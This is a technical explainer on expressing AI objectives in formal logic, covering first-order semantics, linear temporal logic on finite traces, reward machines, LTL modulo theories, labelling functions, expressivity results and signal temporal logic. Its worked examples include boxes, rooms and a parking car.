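# Writing AI objectives in formal logic: how predicates and the identity of objects are fixed

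## What it means to write an objective in logic

An objective is what people build or tell an AI system to bring about. People usually state it as a sentence in ordinary language, such as an instruction to a household robot, or as a numerical score that the system learns to raise during training. A designer can instead express the wanted outcome in formal logic as a formula, which is a string of symbols that follows a fixed grammar. A second set of rules determines whether the formula is true in each situation.

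The motivation for writing objectives in logic is much older than AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) attributes to Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz and Gottlob Frege, at least in part, the view that natural languages are so vague and ambiguous that formal ones should replace them. Writing an objective in logic requires only the more modest view that a formal language is a mathematical model of a natural one and, like any model, leaves things out.

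The case for logic does not depend on machines being bad at English. The lecture notes *Representing Knowledge in First-Order Logic* (2022) go through the ways to misread "I saw the moons of Jupiter with a telescope last night", whose grammar would allow the telescope to be on one of the moons, but grant that large language models generally seem to find the intended meaning. The notes recommend logic because it supports reasoning and planning that people can rely on. An objective in logic also comes with a test of success that gives the same verdict whoever applies it, provided that everyone agrees on what the symbols stand for, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

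### One order, two formulas

Take the order "bring a box to every room". A robot could carry one box through all the rooms in turn, or it could leave a different box in each. First-order logic, the standard formal language for talking about objects and their properties, has a separate formula for each reading. One box for all the rooms:

∃x (Box(x) ∧ ∀y (Room(y) → Brought(x, y)))

A box for each room, possibly a different one each time:

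∀y (Room(y) → ∃x (Box(x) ∧ Brought(x, y)))

Here ∃x means "there is an x such that", ∀y means "for every y", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". Brought(x, y) is true when the robot has at some point carried x into y. The two formulas have the same parts in a different order. The one that starts with ∃x requires the robot to bring the same box into every room, while the one that starts with ∀y allows a different box for each room.

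Linguists call this a scope ambiguity. Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024), in *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with "every farmer owns a donkey". English speakers have access to both readings but normally settle on one, partly from what they know about the world. "Every conference attendee ate a Big Mac" means there were many Big Macs, while "every attendee attended a networking event" probably means there was one event. Kamath and colleagues kept only sentences on which at least three people in four had agreed. When they put the resulting 153 sentences to 68 native speakers, the answers matched the majority reading 90% of the time. That is enough for conversation, but the remaining 10% is a good reason to write down which reading counts in an order that a machine will carry out thousands of times.

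Translating an ambiguous sentence into a formula does not settle which reading the speaker wanted. Someone still has to choose, but others can inspect the choice because no formula has both readings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each symbol in a formal language has exactly one role, and brackets show how the parts are grouped. The English sentence "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy" can be grouped in two ways. The string A ∧ B ∨ C would be ambiguous in the same way, so the grammar excludes it and requires either ((A ∧ B) ∨ C) or (A ∧ (B ∨ C)).

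### A world of two boxes and two rooms

In the formulas above, x and y are variables, which stand for no particular object, and the quantifiers ∀ and ∃ govern them. Box, Room and Brought are predicates, symbols for properties or relations. The language can also contain names, which logicians call individual constants, each standing for one object. A formula in which every variable is governed by a quantifier is a sentence, and it is true or false as it stands. Box(x) on its own is neither true nor false until x is assigned an object.

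These symbols have no meaning without an interpretation. *First-order predicate logic with identity* defines an interpretation as a non-empty set of objects, called the domain, together with an assignment. The assignment gives each name one object from the domain and each predicate a set, called its extension. The extension is a set of objects for a one-place predicate, such as Box, and a set of ordered pairs for a two-place predicate, such as Brought.

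Suppose the domain contains a red box, a blue box, a kitchen and a study, named r, b, k and s. The extension of Box is {red box, blue box} and that of Room is {kitchen, study}. The robot has carried the red box into the kitchen and the blue box into the study, so the extension of Brought is {(red box, kitchen), (blue box, study)}.

We determine truth starting from the smallest formulas. Brought(r, k) is true because the pair (red box, kitchen) belongs to the extension of Brought, and Brought(k, r) is false because (kitchen, red box) does not. To evaluate a quantified sentence, we give an object a fresh name, replace the quantified variable with that name, and check whether the resulting sentence is true. An ∃ sentence is true if the result is true for at least one object in the domain, and a ∀ sentence is true if the result is true for all of them.

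"A box for each room" is true because the conditional is true for everything in the domain. The red box has been in the kitchen and the blue box in the study, so it is true for both rooms. The two boxes are also in the domain, but they are not rooms, so the "if" part is false for them and the conditional counts as true. "One box for all the rooms" is false, since the red box has never been in the study and the blue box has never been in the kitchen. When a sentence φ is true under an interpretation I, logicians write I ⊨ φ and say that I satisfies φ.

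| What the robot has done | A box for each room | One box for all the rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Red box to the kitchen, blue box to the study | true | false |
| Red box to the kitchen, then to the study | true | true |
| Both boxes to the kitchen only | false | false |

There are four ways to pair a box with a room, and so 16 possible extensions for Brought if it relates only boxes to rooms. Nine of them satisfy "a box for each room". Seven satisfy "one box for all the rooms", and those seven are all among the nine. The readings differ only in the other two, where each box has been brought to exactly one room and the rooms are different. A tester who tried outcomes at random would usually see the two formulas agree.

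The equality sign has the same meaning under every interpretation. The sentence r = b is true just when the names r and b stand for the same object, and an interpretation may give one object two names. Two variables can also stand for the same object. The sentence ∃x ∃y (Brought(x, k) ∧ Brought(y, k)) is true even if the red box is the only thing brought to the kitchen, because x and y can both be the red box. A designer who wants two different things has to add ¬(x = y), "x is not y". The training method in Ståhlberg and Geffner's *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) adds such inequalities when it turns a goal about particular blocks into a goal about any blocks. It replaces the names with variables and adds an inequality for each pair of variables.

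Every other name and predicate can be given any interpretation. *Representing Knowledge in First-Order Logic* warns that a symbol spelled "weight" might refer to surface area, and that even the sign < has no built-in meaning. The textbook chapter *Logic* gives the example of a small language with the names "john" and "mary" and the predicate "married". One permissible interpretation assigns "john" to Lizzie Borden and "mary" to the pharaoh Thutmose III, and takes "married" as the relation between shoe salesmen and their customers. For Box(x) to be true of boxes, something other than the grammar has to fix its meaning.

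### From a formula to a reward

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error, usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A state represents the current situation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a board position in a game and, for a robot, its position, velocity, sensor readings and battery level. The reward function gives each step a number, which the system needs in order to learn.

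The word "Markov" refers to a restriction. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it, the transition and the reward depend on the current state and action alone, and not on how the process arrived there. The system learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward at the start, R₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.35 if it arrives after ten steps and about 0.12 if it arrives after twenty.

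To turn a goal formula into a reward, the designer assigns 1 when the formula is true and 0 otherwise. Each state then serves as an interpretation, because it determines which pairs are in the extension of a predicate such as Brought. If the episode ends at the first success, the system receives the reward of 1 only once, and discounting favours policies that reach the goal sooner.

The simplest goals written in logic come from automated planning. Ståhlberg and Geffner represent both a state and a goal as sets of basic statements about named objects, such as {Brought(r, k), Brought(b, s)}. The system has reached the goal when the state includes every statement in the goal. They mention that this is usually scored with either a reward only on reaching the goal or a constant penalty until then, and they choose a penalty of −1 per step.

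In the toy world, the current positions of the boxes do not show where the red box has been. If the state records only positions, a reward based on the current state cannot reflect whether Brought(r, k) is true. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) therefore attaches the reward to the whole trajectory, the full sequence of what happened. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on whether the trajectory satisfies the specification. Temporal operators, which are symbols for "eventually" or "until", let a formula express conditions on the trajectory directly.

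### Six faults that people call "ambiguity"

An order can go wrong in several ways, which the literature does not distinguish carefully. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, found robotics papers that treat ambiguity and uncertainty as the same thing and others that overlook vagueness. They propose using "uncertainty" for incomplete knowledge, "vagueness" for concepts with unclear boundaries, and "ambiguity" for expressions with two or more interpretations. A finer division into six kinds of problem is more useful for writing objectives, because the remedies differ.

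The words in "bring a box to every room" are clear, but the sentence's structure is ambiguous. Formal syntax alone removes this ambiguity.

In "put the bat in the box", the bat may be sports equipment or an animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) classifies this as lexical ambiguity. The logic's grammar allows a symbol only one of these senses but doesn't determine which, so the designer stipulates a definition. The designer states that Bat(x) is true of baseball bats and nothing else, and introduces another symbol for the animals.

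A term can be vague even when it has only one relevant sense. "Heavy" has one in "bring the heavy boxes", but for some boxes nothing settles whether they are heavy. Kennedy's *Ambiguity and vagueness* locates this uncertainty in the meaning of the term itself, whereas ambiguity concerns how one level of representation maps onto another. A designer can often make a vague predicate more precise by stipulating a cutoff. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019), for example, suggests calling a man tall if and only if he measures at least 1.835 metres. However, a predicate with a stipulated cutoff may not pick out the things the speaker cared about.

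Decreeing where a predicate applies helps less with open texture, a term introduced by the philosopher Friedrich Waismann in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts define a predicate as open-textured if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts determine whether the predicate applies. They quote the example of "mother". Speakers could long take for granted that the woman who produces the ovum also carries the foetus, and usually that she rears the child. Once technology separates these roles, the established use of the word doesn't determine who the real mother is. Everyone can see beforehand where the doubtful cases of "heavy" lie, but with an open-textured predicate nobody knows where to draw the extra line until an unusual case turns up.

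Reference is uncertain when somebody says "pick up the apple on the table" and there are several apples. Each is clearly an apple, so the predicate is not the problem. Sun and colleagues class this as ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term more strictly, and by its standard a phrase like "one of my sisters" would not be ambiguous, because its meaning is clear even though it leaves open which sister. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) uses the term more broadly and counts "the large chair" as referential ambiguity, though it acknowledges that several chairs fit because "large" is vague. Translating the instruction into logic does not remove the problem. If the designer writes the goal with ∃x, any apple will satisfy it, which may not be what the speaker wanted. If the designer uses a name, something still has to link that name to one apple on the table.

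The remaining problem is faulty measurement, which can occur even when the formula's meaning is exact. In a working system, a piece of code or a trained classifier, called the labelling function, labels each basic statement true or false at each moment. In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) describe a warehouse robot whose goal includes the condition weight < 10. If the scale shows 9.8 for a box that weighs 10.4, the robot earns its reward even though the formula is false. Olivieri and colleagues object that most research treats labelling functions as black boxes, which they consider prone to error. They instead use a general-purpose solver to evaluate the arithmetic in the formula. This removes mistakes in hand-written code, but the solver still relies on the scale's reading.

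Brackets and dictionary definitions are not enough to fix what an objective means, and two questions remain. The first is what fixes a predicate's extension, that is, which things count as boxes, or as heavy. This question covers vagueness, open texture and much of the trouble with measurement, since the labels a system computes may not match the extension its designers intended. The second is what fixes which object a name or variable stands for at a given moment, over time, and when the system's representation of the world changes. In the toy world a written list answers both questions, but a real house has no such list, and the robot may meet a crate without a lid, or a box that was red until someone painted it blue.

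## Temporal logic and reward machines, from simple symbols to first-order formulas

Suppose the robot has to carry the red box into the kitchen and then into the study. Both rooms open off a hall, where the box starts, and the state records only whether the box is in the hall, the kitchen or the study. A reward for arriving in the study also goes to a robot that skipped the kitchen. Adding a reward for arriving in the kitchen doesn't help, since the robot can collect it repeatedly by going back and forth. The move from the hall into the study should earn 1 if the box has already been in the kitchen and 0 otherwise, but the state is the same in both cases.

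A policy based on this state fails too. If it fixes one action per state, the robot always leaves the hall through the same door, so it either never visits the kitchen or moves back and forth between the kitchen and the hall forever. Researchers call history-dependent rewards non-Markovian. They usually handle them by writing the condition on the history as a temporal logic formula, translating the formula into a finite automaton, and adding the automaton's state to the robot's.

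### Formulas about finite histories

Linear temporal logic (LTL) began as a language for specifying concurrent programs, and its formulas describe infinite sequences of instants. A robot's task usually ends, so most work on rewards uses LTLf, the same language applied to finite sequences. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, build its formulas from simple symbols such as A and B, which are true or false at each instant and have no internal structure:

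φ ::= A | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | Xφ | φ₁ U φ₂

A formula is therefore a symbol, the negation of a formula, two formulas joined by "and", or a formula built with one of the temporal operators X ("next") and U ("until"). A trace is a finite sequence of sets, each containing the symbols that are true at one instant. In the trace {A}, ∅, {B}, A is true at the first instant, nothing at the second and B at the third. These rules determine whether a formula is true at instant i of a trace:

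- A symbol is true at i if it belongs to the set at i.
- ¬φ is true at i if φ is not, and φ₁ ∧ φ₂ is true at i if both parts are.
- Xφ is true at i if i is not the last instant and φ is true at i + 1.
- φ₁ U φ₂ is true at i if φ₂ is true at some instant j, which may be i itself or any later one, and φ₁ is true at every instant from i up to but not including j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first instant. "Eventually φ", written Fφ, abbreviates "true U φ". Since "true" imposes no condition on the instants before j, Fφ requires only that φ hold at some instant. "Always φ", written Gφ, abbreviates ¬F¬φ, which means that there is no instant at which φ fails.

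Some formulas change meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, GFφ means that φ holds infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace it means only that φ holds at the last instant, since no later instant could satisfy the "eventually". A designer who writes GF Charged to make a robot keep returning to its charger has then required only that the battery be full at the end of the episode.

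"A, then B" can be written as F(A ∧ F B), but this formula is also true when A and B happen at the same instant, since "eventually" (F) includes the present. F(A ∧ X F B) requires B to come strictly later. Both formulas allow an extra B before the first A, which the designer can exclude by adding (¬B) U A.

| Trace | F(A ∧ F B) | F(A ∧ X F B) | F(A ∧ X F B) ∧ ((¬B) U A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A}, ∅, {B} | true | true | true |
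| {A, B} | true | false | false |
| {B}, {A}, {B} | true | true | false |
| {B}, {A} | false | false | false |

Including X in the formula makes no difference for the box, because the box can't be in two rooms at once. It does matter whether the box may go to the study early, and the phrase "and afterwards into the study" is ambiguous about that.

### An automaton for "A, then B"

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, a start state, some accepting states, and a rule that gives the next state from the current one and the symbols true at that instant. Three states are enough for F(A ∧ X F B):

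| State | History so far | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ (start) | no A | q₁ if A is true now, otherwise q₀ |
| q₁ | A, with no B after it | q₂ if B is true now, otherwise q₁ |
| q₂ (accepting) | A and later B | q₂ |

On the trace {B}, {A}, ∅, {B}, the automaton starts in q₀, stays there at the first B, moves to q₁ at A, stays in q₁ at ∅ and ends in q₂ at the second B. Removing the X from the formula changes one entry in the table, so that an instant with both A and B leads from q₀ straight to q₂.

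Standard software translates any LTLf formula into such an automaton. In the worst case, the number of states grows double-exponentially with the length of the formula, but Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) note in *DeepDFA* that the number is often quite small in practice.

An automaton becomes a reward machine when its transitions carry rewards. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) defines a reward machine as a set of machine states, a start state, a rule for the next machine state, and a rule that assigns a reward function to each transition. In the box example, the transition from q₁ to q₂ gives a reward of 1 and every other transition gives 0. Designers can also draw a reward machine by hand, without a formula, and can add a small reward for reaching q₁ if the robot would otherwise rarely find the kitchen.

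Giving a reward on arrival in the accepting state suits formulas that stay true once they become true. But a robot can satisfy "Never enter the hall with muddy wheels" for an hour and then violate it. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, treat such conditions separately. Once the robot violates one, their monitor gives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the trace, so that the robot cannot recover the lost reward.

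The last step combines the automaton and the environment into one system, called the product, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. When the robot acts, the environment moves from s to some s′, the labelling function gives the symbols that are true in s′, and the automaton moves from q to the state q′ that its table lists for q and those symbols.

With three positions for the box and three automaton states there are nine pairs. If the episode ends on success, the robot can reach only five of them:

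- (hall, q₀), the start;
- (study, q₀), where the box went to the study too early;
- (kitchen, q₁);
- (hall, q₁), on the way back from the kitchen;
- (study, q₂), the end.

The hall now appears as two different states. Moving into the study earns 1 from (hall, q₁) and 0 from (hall, q₀). The reward depends only on the current pair and the action, so it is Markovian again and ordinary learning methods apply. The policy can also choose a different door in each state. Adalat and Belardinelli prove that, in the product built with their monitors, a policy that depends only on the current pair is enough to pursue the history-dependent goal optimally. The drawback is a larger state space, at worst the number of environment states times the number of automaton states.

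### Where A and B get their meaning

Only the labelling function connects A with the red box in the kitchen and B with the red box in the study. The formula, the automaton and the construction of the product do not refer to boxes or rooms. In the definition Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use, the labelling function takes a state, an action and the resulting state, and returns the set of symbols that are true of that step. Here it returns {A} for the kitchen, {B} for the study and ∅ for the hall.

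Swapping the kitchen and the study in that function makes the robot learn the reverse order. A function that returns A when the battery is full and B when the robot is at the front door turns the task into "charge, then leave". The formula stays the same in both cases. A symbol like A takes no argument, so its equivalent of an extension is the set of steps at which it is true, and whoever writes the labelling function chooses that set.

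According to Umili and colleagues, the large majority of work on temporal tasks in reinforcement learning assumes that the system observes the symbols perfectly, while some groups start from a labelling function that is sometimes wrong. Umili and colleagues give their system the formula without the labelling function, and it learns from data which observations belong to which symbol.

One example task is set in a world modelled on Minecraft. The agent has to visit a pickaxe and a gem in either order, then reach a door, while avoiding lava. The system can learn from the rewards to tell lava from a door, but it can't learn which of two symbols stands for the pickaxe and which for the gem, because swapping the two never changes a reward. In general, a system learning from a formula can distinguish between possible meanings of its symbols only if they would lead to different rewards.

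### First-order formulas inside temporal ones

Olivieri and colleagues try to move as much of this meaning as possible out of the code and into the formula. They define A for their warehouse robot as

(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ i = "H123" ∧ weight < 10

where (x, y) is the robot's position, (x₀, y₀) the object's, r a tolerance, and i the ID of an object. If the object is at (3, 4), r is 0.5 and the robot stands at (3.3, 4.2), the squared distance is 0.13, which is below 0.25, so the first condition is true. In plain LTLf this whole line is one opaque symbol, and someone has to write code that computes the distance, looks up the object in an inventory and compares the weight. A task with another object or another threshold may need new code.

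The language they use is LTLf modulo theories, or LTLfMT, which Geatti, Gianola and Gigante (2022), in *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, introduced. It replaces the simple symbols of LTLf with first-order formulas. Its grammar has four layers, shown here without the weak form of the lookahead operator:

t ::= v | w | c | f(t₁, …, tₖ) | ○v

α ::= p(t₁, …, tₖ)

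λ ::= α | ¬α | λ₁ ∨ λ₂ | λ₁ ∧ λ₂ | ∃w λ | ∀w λ

φ ::= ⊤ | λ | φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | Xφ | X̃φ | φ₁ U φ₂

The t layer contains terms, which stand for values. A term is a variable v whose value comes from the state, a variable w used with a quantifier, a constant c such as 10 or "H123", a function such as addition applied to other terms, or the lookahead ○v. The lookahead stands for the value v will have at the next instant. The α layer applies a predicate such as < or = to terms, and the λ layer combines the results with "and", "or" and quantifiers. Temporal operators appear only in the φ layer. X̃ is a weak "next", which also counts as true at the last instant.

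The "theories" in the name restrict which interpretations are allowed. In every interpretation allowed by the theory of real arithmetic, for example, < means "less than". A trace consists of one fixed interpretation M and an assignment of values to the state variables at each instant. The values of x, y and weight therefore change from step to step, while the meanings of <, + and "H123" stay the same. The ID "H123" is a simple example of a name that always stands for the same thing.

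The full logic is undecidable: no procedure can take any formula and always determine correctly whether some trace satisfies it. Lookahead over the integers is enough to cause this. Consider a program with two counters whose instructions add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. Such programs are simple, but they can carry out any computation. Let the variables a and b hold the counters and let ℓ hold the number of the current line. The instruction "at line 4, add 1 to a and go to line 5" becomes

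G(ℓ = 4 → (○a = a + 1 ∧ ○b = b ∧ ○ℓ = 5))

where ○b = b keeps the other counter unchanged. A designer can write one such condition per instruction, then add that the trace starts at line 1 with both counters at zero and that ℓ eventually reaches the final line. Any trace that satisfies the whole formula begins with a complete run of the program, so one exists exactly when the program halts. Alan Turing proved that no procedure determines this for every program.

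If the underlying theory is decidable, a computer can still find a satisfying trace whenever one exists. For a fixed length, whether some trace of that length satisfies the formula is a first-order question without temporal operators, so the computer can check length 1, then 2, then 3. If no trace satisfies the formula, the search may never stop. Geatti and colleagues gave a more refined procedure of this kind and built it into a tool called BLACK.

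Researchers later looked for restrictions under which the search always ends. In *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)*, Geatti, Gianola and colleagues (2023) add a pruning rule that makes the search terminate for every formula with a property they call finite memory. *First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended Version)* (2025) allows quantifiers only in the axioms of the theory, not in the formulas themselves.

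A reward depends on whether one recorded trace satisfies the formula, and a computer can check that even with lookahead, as long as the theory is decidable. Undecidability causes problems earlier, when a designer wants to know whether an objective is achievable or wants an automaton for it. A finite automaton can't store an arbitrary real number from one step to compare it with the next.

Olivieri and colleagues therefore remove the lookahead and keep everything else. They argue that comparing values across steps is neither natural nor useful in a reward, and that the first-order layer should only capture what is available to the agent now. This seems too strong, because "never brake hard" is a natural thing to want from a vehicle, and it compares the speed at one step with the speed at the next. The restriction matters little in this case, though, because the designer can add the previous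 speed to the state.

Without lookahead, every first-order part of a formula concerns a single instant, and translation into LTLf is mechanical. The procedure first replaces each atomic formula that has no quantified variables with a fresh letter, then does the same for each remaining first-order part. One of their examples tells a car to stay within a strip of a car park while visiting a point a and then a point b:

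G(x ≥ x_min ∧ x ≤ x_max) ∧ F((x − x_a)² + (y − y_a)² < r_a² ∧ F((x − x_b)² + (y − y_b)² < r_b²))

This becomes the ordinary LTLf formula G α₁ ∧ F(α₂ ∧ F α₃), which existing software turns into an automaton. At each training step, the general-purpose solver (an SMT solver) determines which of α₁, α₂ and α₃ are true. Olivieri and colleagues describe the solver as an extremely general labelling function.

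Whether the solver can always return an answer now depends on the theory. Real arithmetic is decidable even with quantifiers, because a procedure can convert any quantified formula into an equivalent one without them. In theories where quantifiers cause undecidability, the designer has to avoid them.

When a formula has no quantifiers and the state supplies every value, evaluating it is plain arithmetic, and a line of ordinary code would work as well as a solver. The benefit of Olivieri and colleagues' approach is that a new task needs only a new formula, and anyone can read the definition of A instead of searching for it in a program. The formula explicitly defines A in terms of x, y, i and weight, but their values still come from sensors and databases.

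### Training a car to park

Olivieri and colleagues tested the approach in two simulated settings, a car in an empty car park and a robot arm with two joints. The car's state consists of its position, velocity and orientation, and its actions are throttle and steering. There were four parking tasks:

| Task | What the formula requires |
|---|---|
| task_1 | pass a checkpoint, then reach a goal position |
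| task_2 | pass two checkpoints in either order, then reach the goal position |
| parking_1 | pass one checkpoint, then park in a given spot with the right orientation |
| parking_2 | pass two checkpoints in either order, then park in a given spot with the right orientation |

The car receives a reward only when it has completed the whole task, which it almost never does by driving at random. The experiments compared four ways of learning from such rare rewards, with 20 runs for each. All four used the same learning algorithm, DDPG, on the same product of environment and automaton, but they differed in the artificial experience they added.

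CRM (counterfactual experiences for reward machines) copies each real step once for every state of the automaton and recomputes the reward. In the example with the boxes, a robot that skipped the kitchen gets no reward in the study, but a copy of that step with q₁ in place of q₀ gets a reward of 1. The robot thus learns what reward the trip would have brought if it had visited the kitchen first. It doesn't have to drive any further to learn this, because the learner simulates the automaton. HER (hindsight experience replay) takes a failed run and treats the state where it ended as if that had been the goal. CRM-HER combines the two and applies hindsight to both the real runs and the copies. The baseline added none of these methods.

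CRM-HER was the only method that learned parking_2. For that task, the researchers lengthened episodes from 200 to 300 steps and raised the batch size from 256 to 1,024 so that the algorithms could learn a meaningful policy. The baseline failed completely on both tasks that included orientation. CRM matched the best methods on task_1 and task_2 but fell behind on tasks where the goal was hard to find. No method was best on all three robot arm tasks, though CRM-HER learned faster on two of them.

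The four learning methods being compared all received the same formulas, so the results don't measure whether first-order formulas do better than hand-written labels. The tasks used only arithmetic without quantifiers. They did not include object IDs, the part of the warehouse example that would set the language apart from earlier work with inequalities.

The parking formula also illustrates how far an exact condition can be from the word it replaces. Its final part is

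|x − a| + 0.2|y − b| + 0.02|sin θ − c| + 0.02|cos θ − d| < 0.0144

with c = 0 and d = 1, where θ is the angle of the car. If the position is perfect, the first two terms are zero, and the condition reduces to |sin θ| + |cos θ − 1| < 0.72. That holds for any angle up to about 33 degrees. A car standing that far askew in its space has satisfied the formula for parking correctly. The definition leaves no doubt about which positions count, and few drivers would accept all of them.

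### Following one box through time

In the grammar of LTLfMT, a quantifier can stand only in front of a λ formula, and λ formulas contain no temporal operators. Quantifiers therefore always sit inside the temporal operators and never outside them. This rules out an ordinary kind of objective: some box is picked up, and later that same box is delivered. Its natural form would be

∃b F(PickedUp(b) ∧ X F Delivered(b))

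Here one quantifier governs b at both times, so both predicates concern the same box. The grammar doesn't generate this formula. The closest it allows is

F((∃b PickedUp(b)) ∧ X F ∃b Delivered(b))

and the two occurrences of b in it have nothing to do with each other. The translation into LTLf makes this plain, since it replaces ∃b PickedUp(b) with a letter P and ∃b Delivered(b) with a letter D. What is left is F(P ∧ X F D), in which no boxes remain. Suppose the blue box was already on the robot's tray when the episode began. The robot can pick up the red box, deliver the blue one and collect the reward. With "inspected" and "shipped" as the predicates the loophole is wider still, because the robot can inspect one box and ship another.

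With the lookahead that Olivieri and colleagues removed, a designer could require that the same box be picked up and later delivered. The designer would add a variable u, require ○u = u at every step before the last so that its value never changes, and write F(PickedUp(u) ∧ X F Delivered(u)). This works for checking whether a suitable trace exists, because the search can assign u any value. It works less well for a reward, because the values of variables come from the robot's state and something would have to set u to the right box in advance.

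If the warehouse has a finite list of IDs, the designer can avoid the quantifier by writing out one case per box:

F(PickedUp("H123") ∧ X F Delivered("H123")) ∨ F(PickedUp("S456") ∧ X F Delivered("S456")) ∨ …

Each part is a legal formula of the fragment, and the constant ensures that both predicates apply to the same ID. The formula's length grows only in proportion to the number of boxes, but the automaton grows exponentially. Its state must record which boxes the robot has picked up so far, because delivering any one of them completes the task. For n boxes, the automaton needs one state for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets of picked-up boxes, plus one accepting state. Two boxes need 5 states, ten need 1,025 and twenty need more than a million.

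A designer can also have the environment keep a state variable that holds the ID of the last box picked up. The formula then compares two values at a single instant, and the automaton stays small. But maintaining this variable takes hand-written code, and the first-order language was meant to make such code unnecessary. Neither method covers a box whose ID nobody knew when the objective was written.

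### What rewards and formulas can express

The problem with the box came from one grammar, but other limits apply to whole families of objectives, and researchers have proved several of them. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a reward on the current state and action can capture. They defined a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each definition, they proved that some environments have tasks that no such reward function can capture.

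Their clearest example has two states and two actions. A policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state, so the two acceptable policies are action 1 in the left state and action 2 in the right, or the reverse. Suppose a reward function makes both of these policies optimal. Then both actions are optimal in each state. Any policy that takes an optimal action in every state is itself optimal, so the policies that take the same action in both states are optimal too, and the reward function can't rank the acceptable policies above them.

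Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. No reward based on the current position and move makes the four acceptable policies better than all others. A temporal formula can express this requirement for the moves the robot actually makes: G Left ∨ G Right ∨ G Up ∨ G Down.

Such cases also arose when Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly every condition they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible. Their polynomial-time algorithm either constructs a suitable reward function for a finite environment or reports that none exists, so a designer with a small enough problem can check before training begins.

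*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to 17 languages for writing objectives and determined, for all 289 ordered pairs, whether the first can express the second. One language can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Neither reward machines nor LTL can express the other.

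LTL can express some rankings of policies that reward machines and Markov rewards cannot. One example is "never enter the lava", judged over an endless run, where a policy's score is its probability of satisfying the formula. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of entering the lava at each step will eventually enter it with probability 1, so it scores 0. With no such chance, the policy would score 1, so even a tiny risk per step makes the score jump. Subramani and colleagues prove that scores based on discounted rewards, including those from a reward machine, change only gradually as a policy changes, so they cannot reproduce this jump. LTL has this advantage only over endless runs, because in an episode of fixed length the probability of staying out of the lava also changes gradually.

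Conversely, numerical rewards can express some preferences that a single LTL formula cannot. An LTL formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so if nothing in the environment or the policy is random, each policy scores exactly 0 or 1. No formula can then rank three policies as best, middling and worst, such as one that delivers by the short route, one that delivers by the long route and one that doesn't deliver.

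Reward machines can also do some kinds of counting that temporal logic cannot express. De Giacomo and Vardi show that LTLf cannot express that a trace has an even number of instants, although a two-state automaton can check this. They propose LDLf, which adds regular expressions and can express every property that finite automata can recognize. Problems such as deciding whether a formula is satisfiable have no higher worst-case complexity in LDLf than in LTLf.

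None of Markov rewards, reward machines or LTL can express objectives such as "succeed at least half the time, and anything above that is equally good". All three score a policy by an average over its trajectories, so raising the chance of a good trajectory always raises the score. Subramani and colleagues also compare formalisms that can express this objective, but they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable to optimise in general.

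### Deadlines and margins

LTLf can express the order of events but not the time between them. "Within thirty seconds" must be written as a number of steps, which works only if every step takes the same amount of time. Several languages from 2025 and 2026 add real time.

*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to reward machines. A transition can have a clock condition, such as y ≤ 14, and can reset clocks to zero. The agent chooses how long to wait as well as what to do. In the paper's running example, a taxi has to pick up a passenger before a deadline but gets more reward for driving slowly. In a smaller example, two runs make the same moves and differ only in the state where they wait for one unit of time. The penalty for waiting is 1 in the first run's state and 4 in the second's. With a discount factor of 0.9, their discounted returns are about 6.4 and 5.1.

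Signal temporal logic (STL) is an older language for measurements that vary over time, such as speed or distance. Its basic statements are inequalities, and its temporal operators have time intervals. For example, F₍₀,₃₀₎(weight < 10), where F stands for "eventually", means the weight is below 10 at some point in the next thirty seconds. STL also has a score called robustness, which measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates a formula. The robustness of weight < 10 is 10 − weight. An "and" formula gets the smaller of its two parts' scores, an "or" formula gets the larger, and an "eventually" formula gets the largest score within the interval.

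Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use STL formulas as the events that drive a reward machine. The rest of the signal is still unknown during an episode, so their software computes lower and upper bounds on the robustness. A transition can depend on either bound passing a threshold. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai construct the machine from the STL formula itself in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026). Their method covers the full language and stores a list of automaton positions and clock readings. Earlier methods had to store long stretches of history or restrict the formulas. They prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

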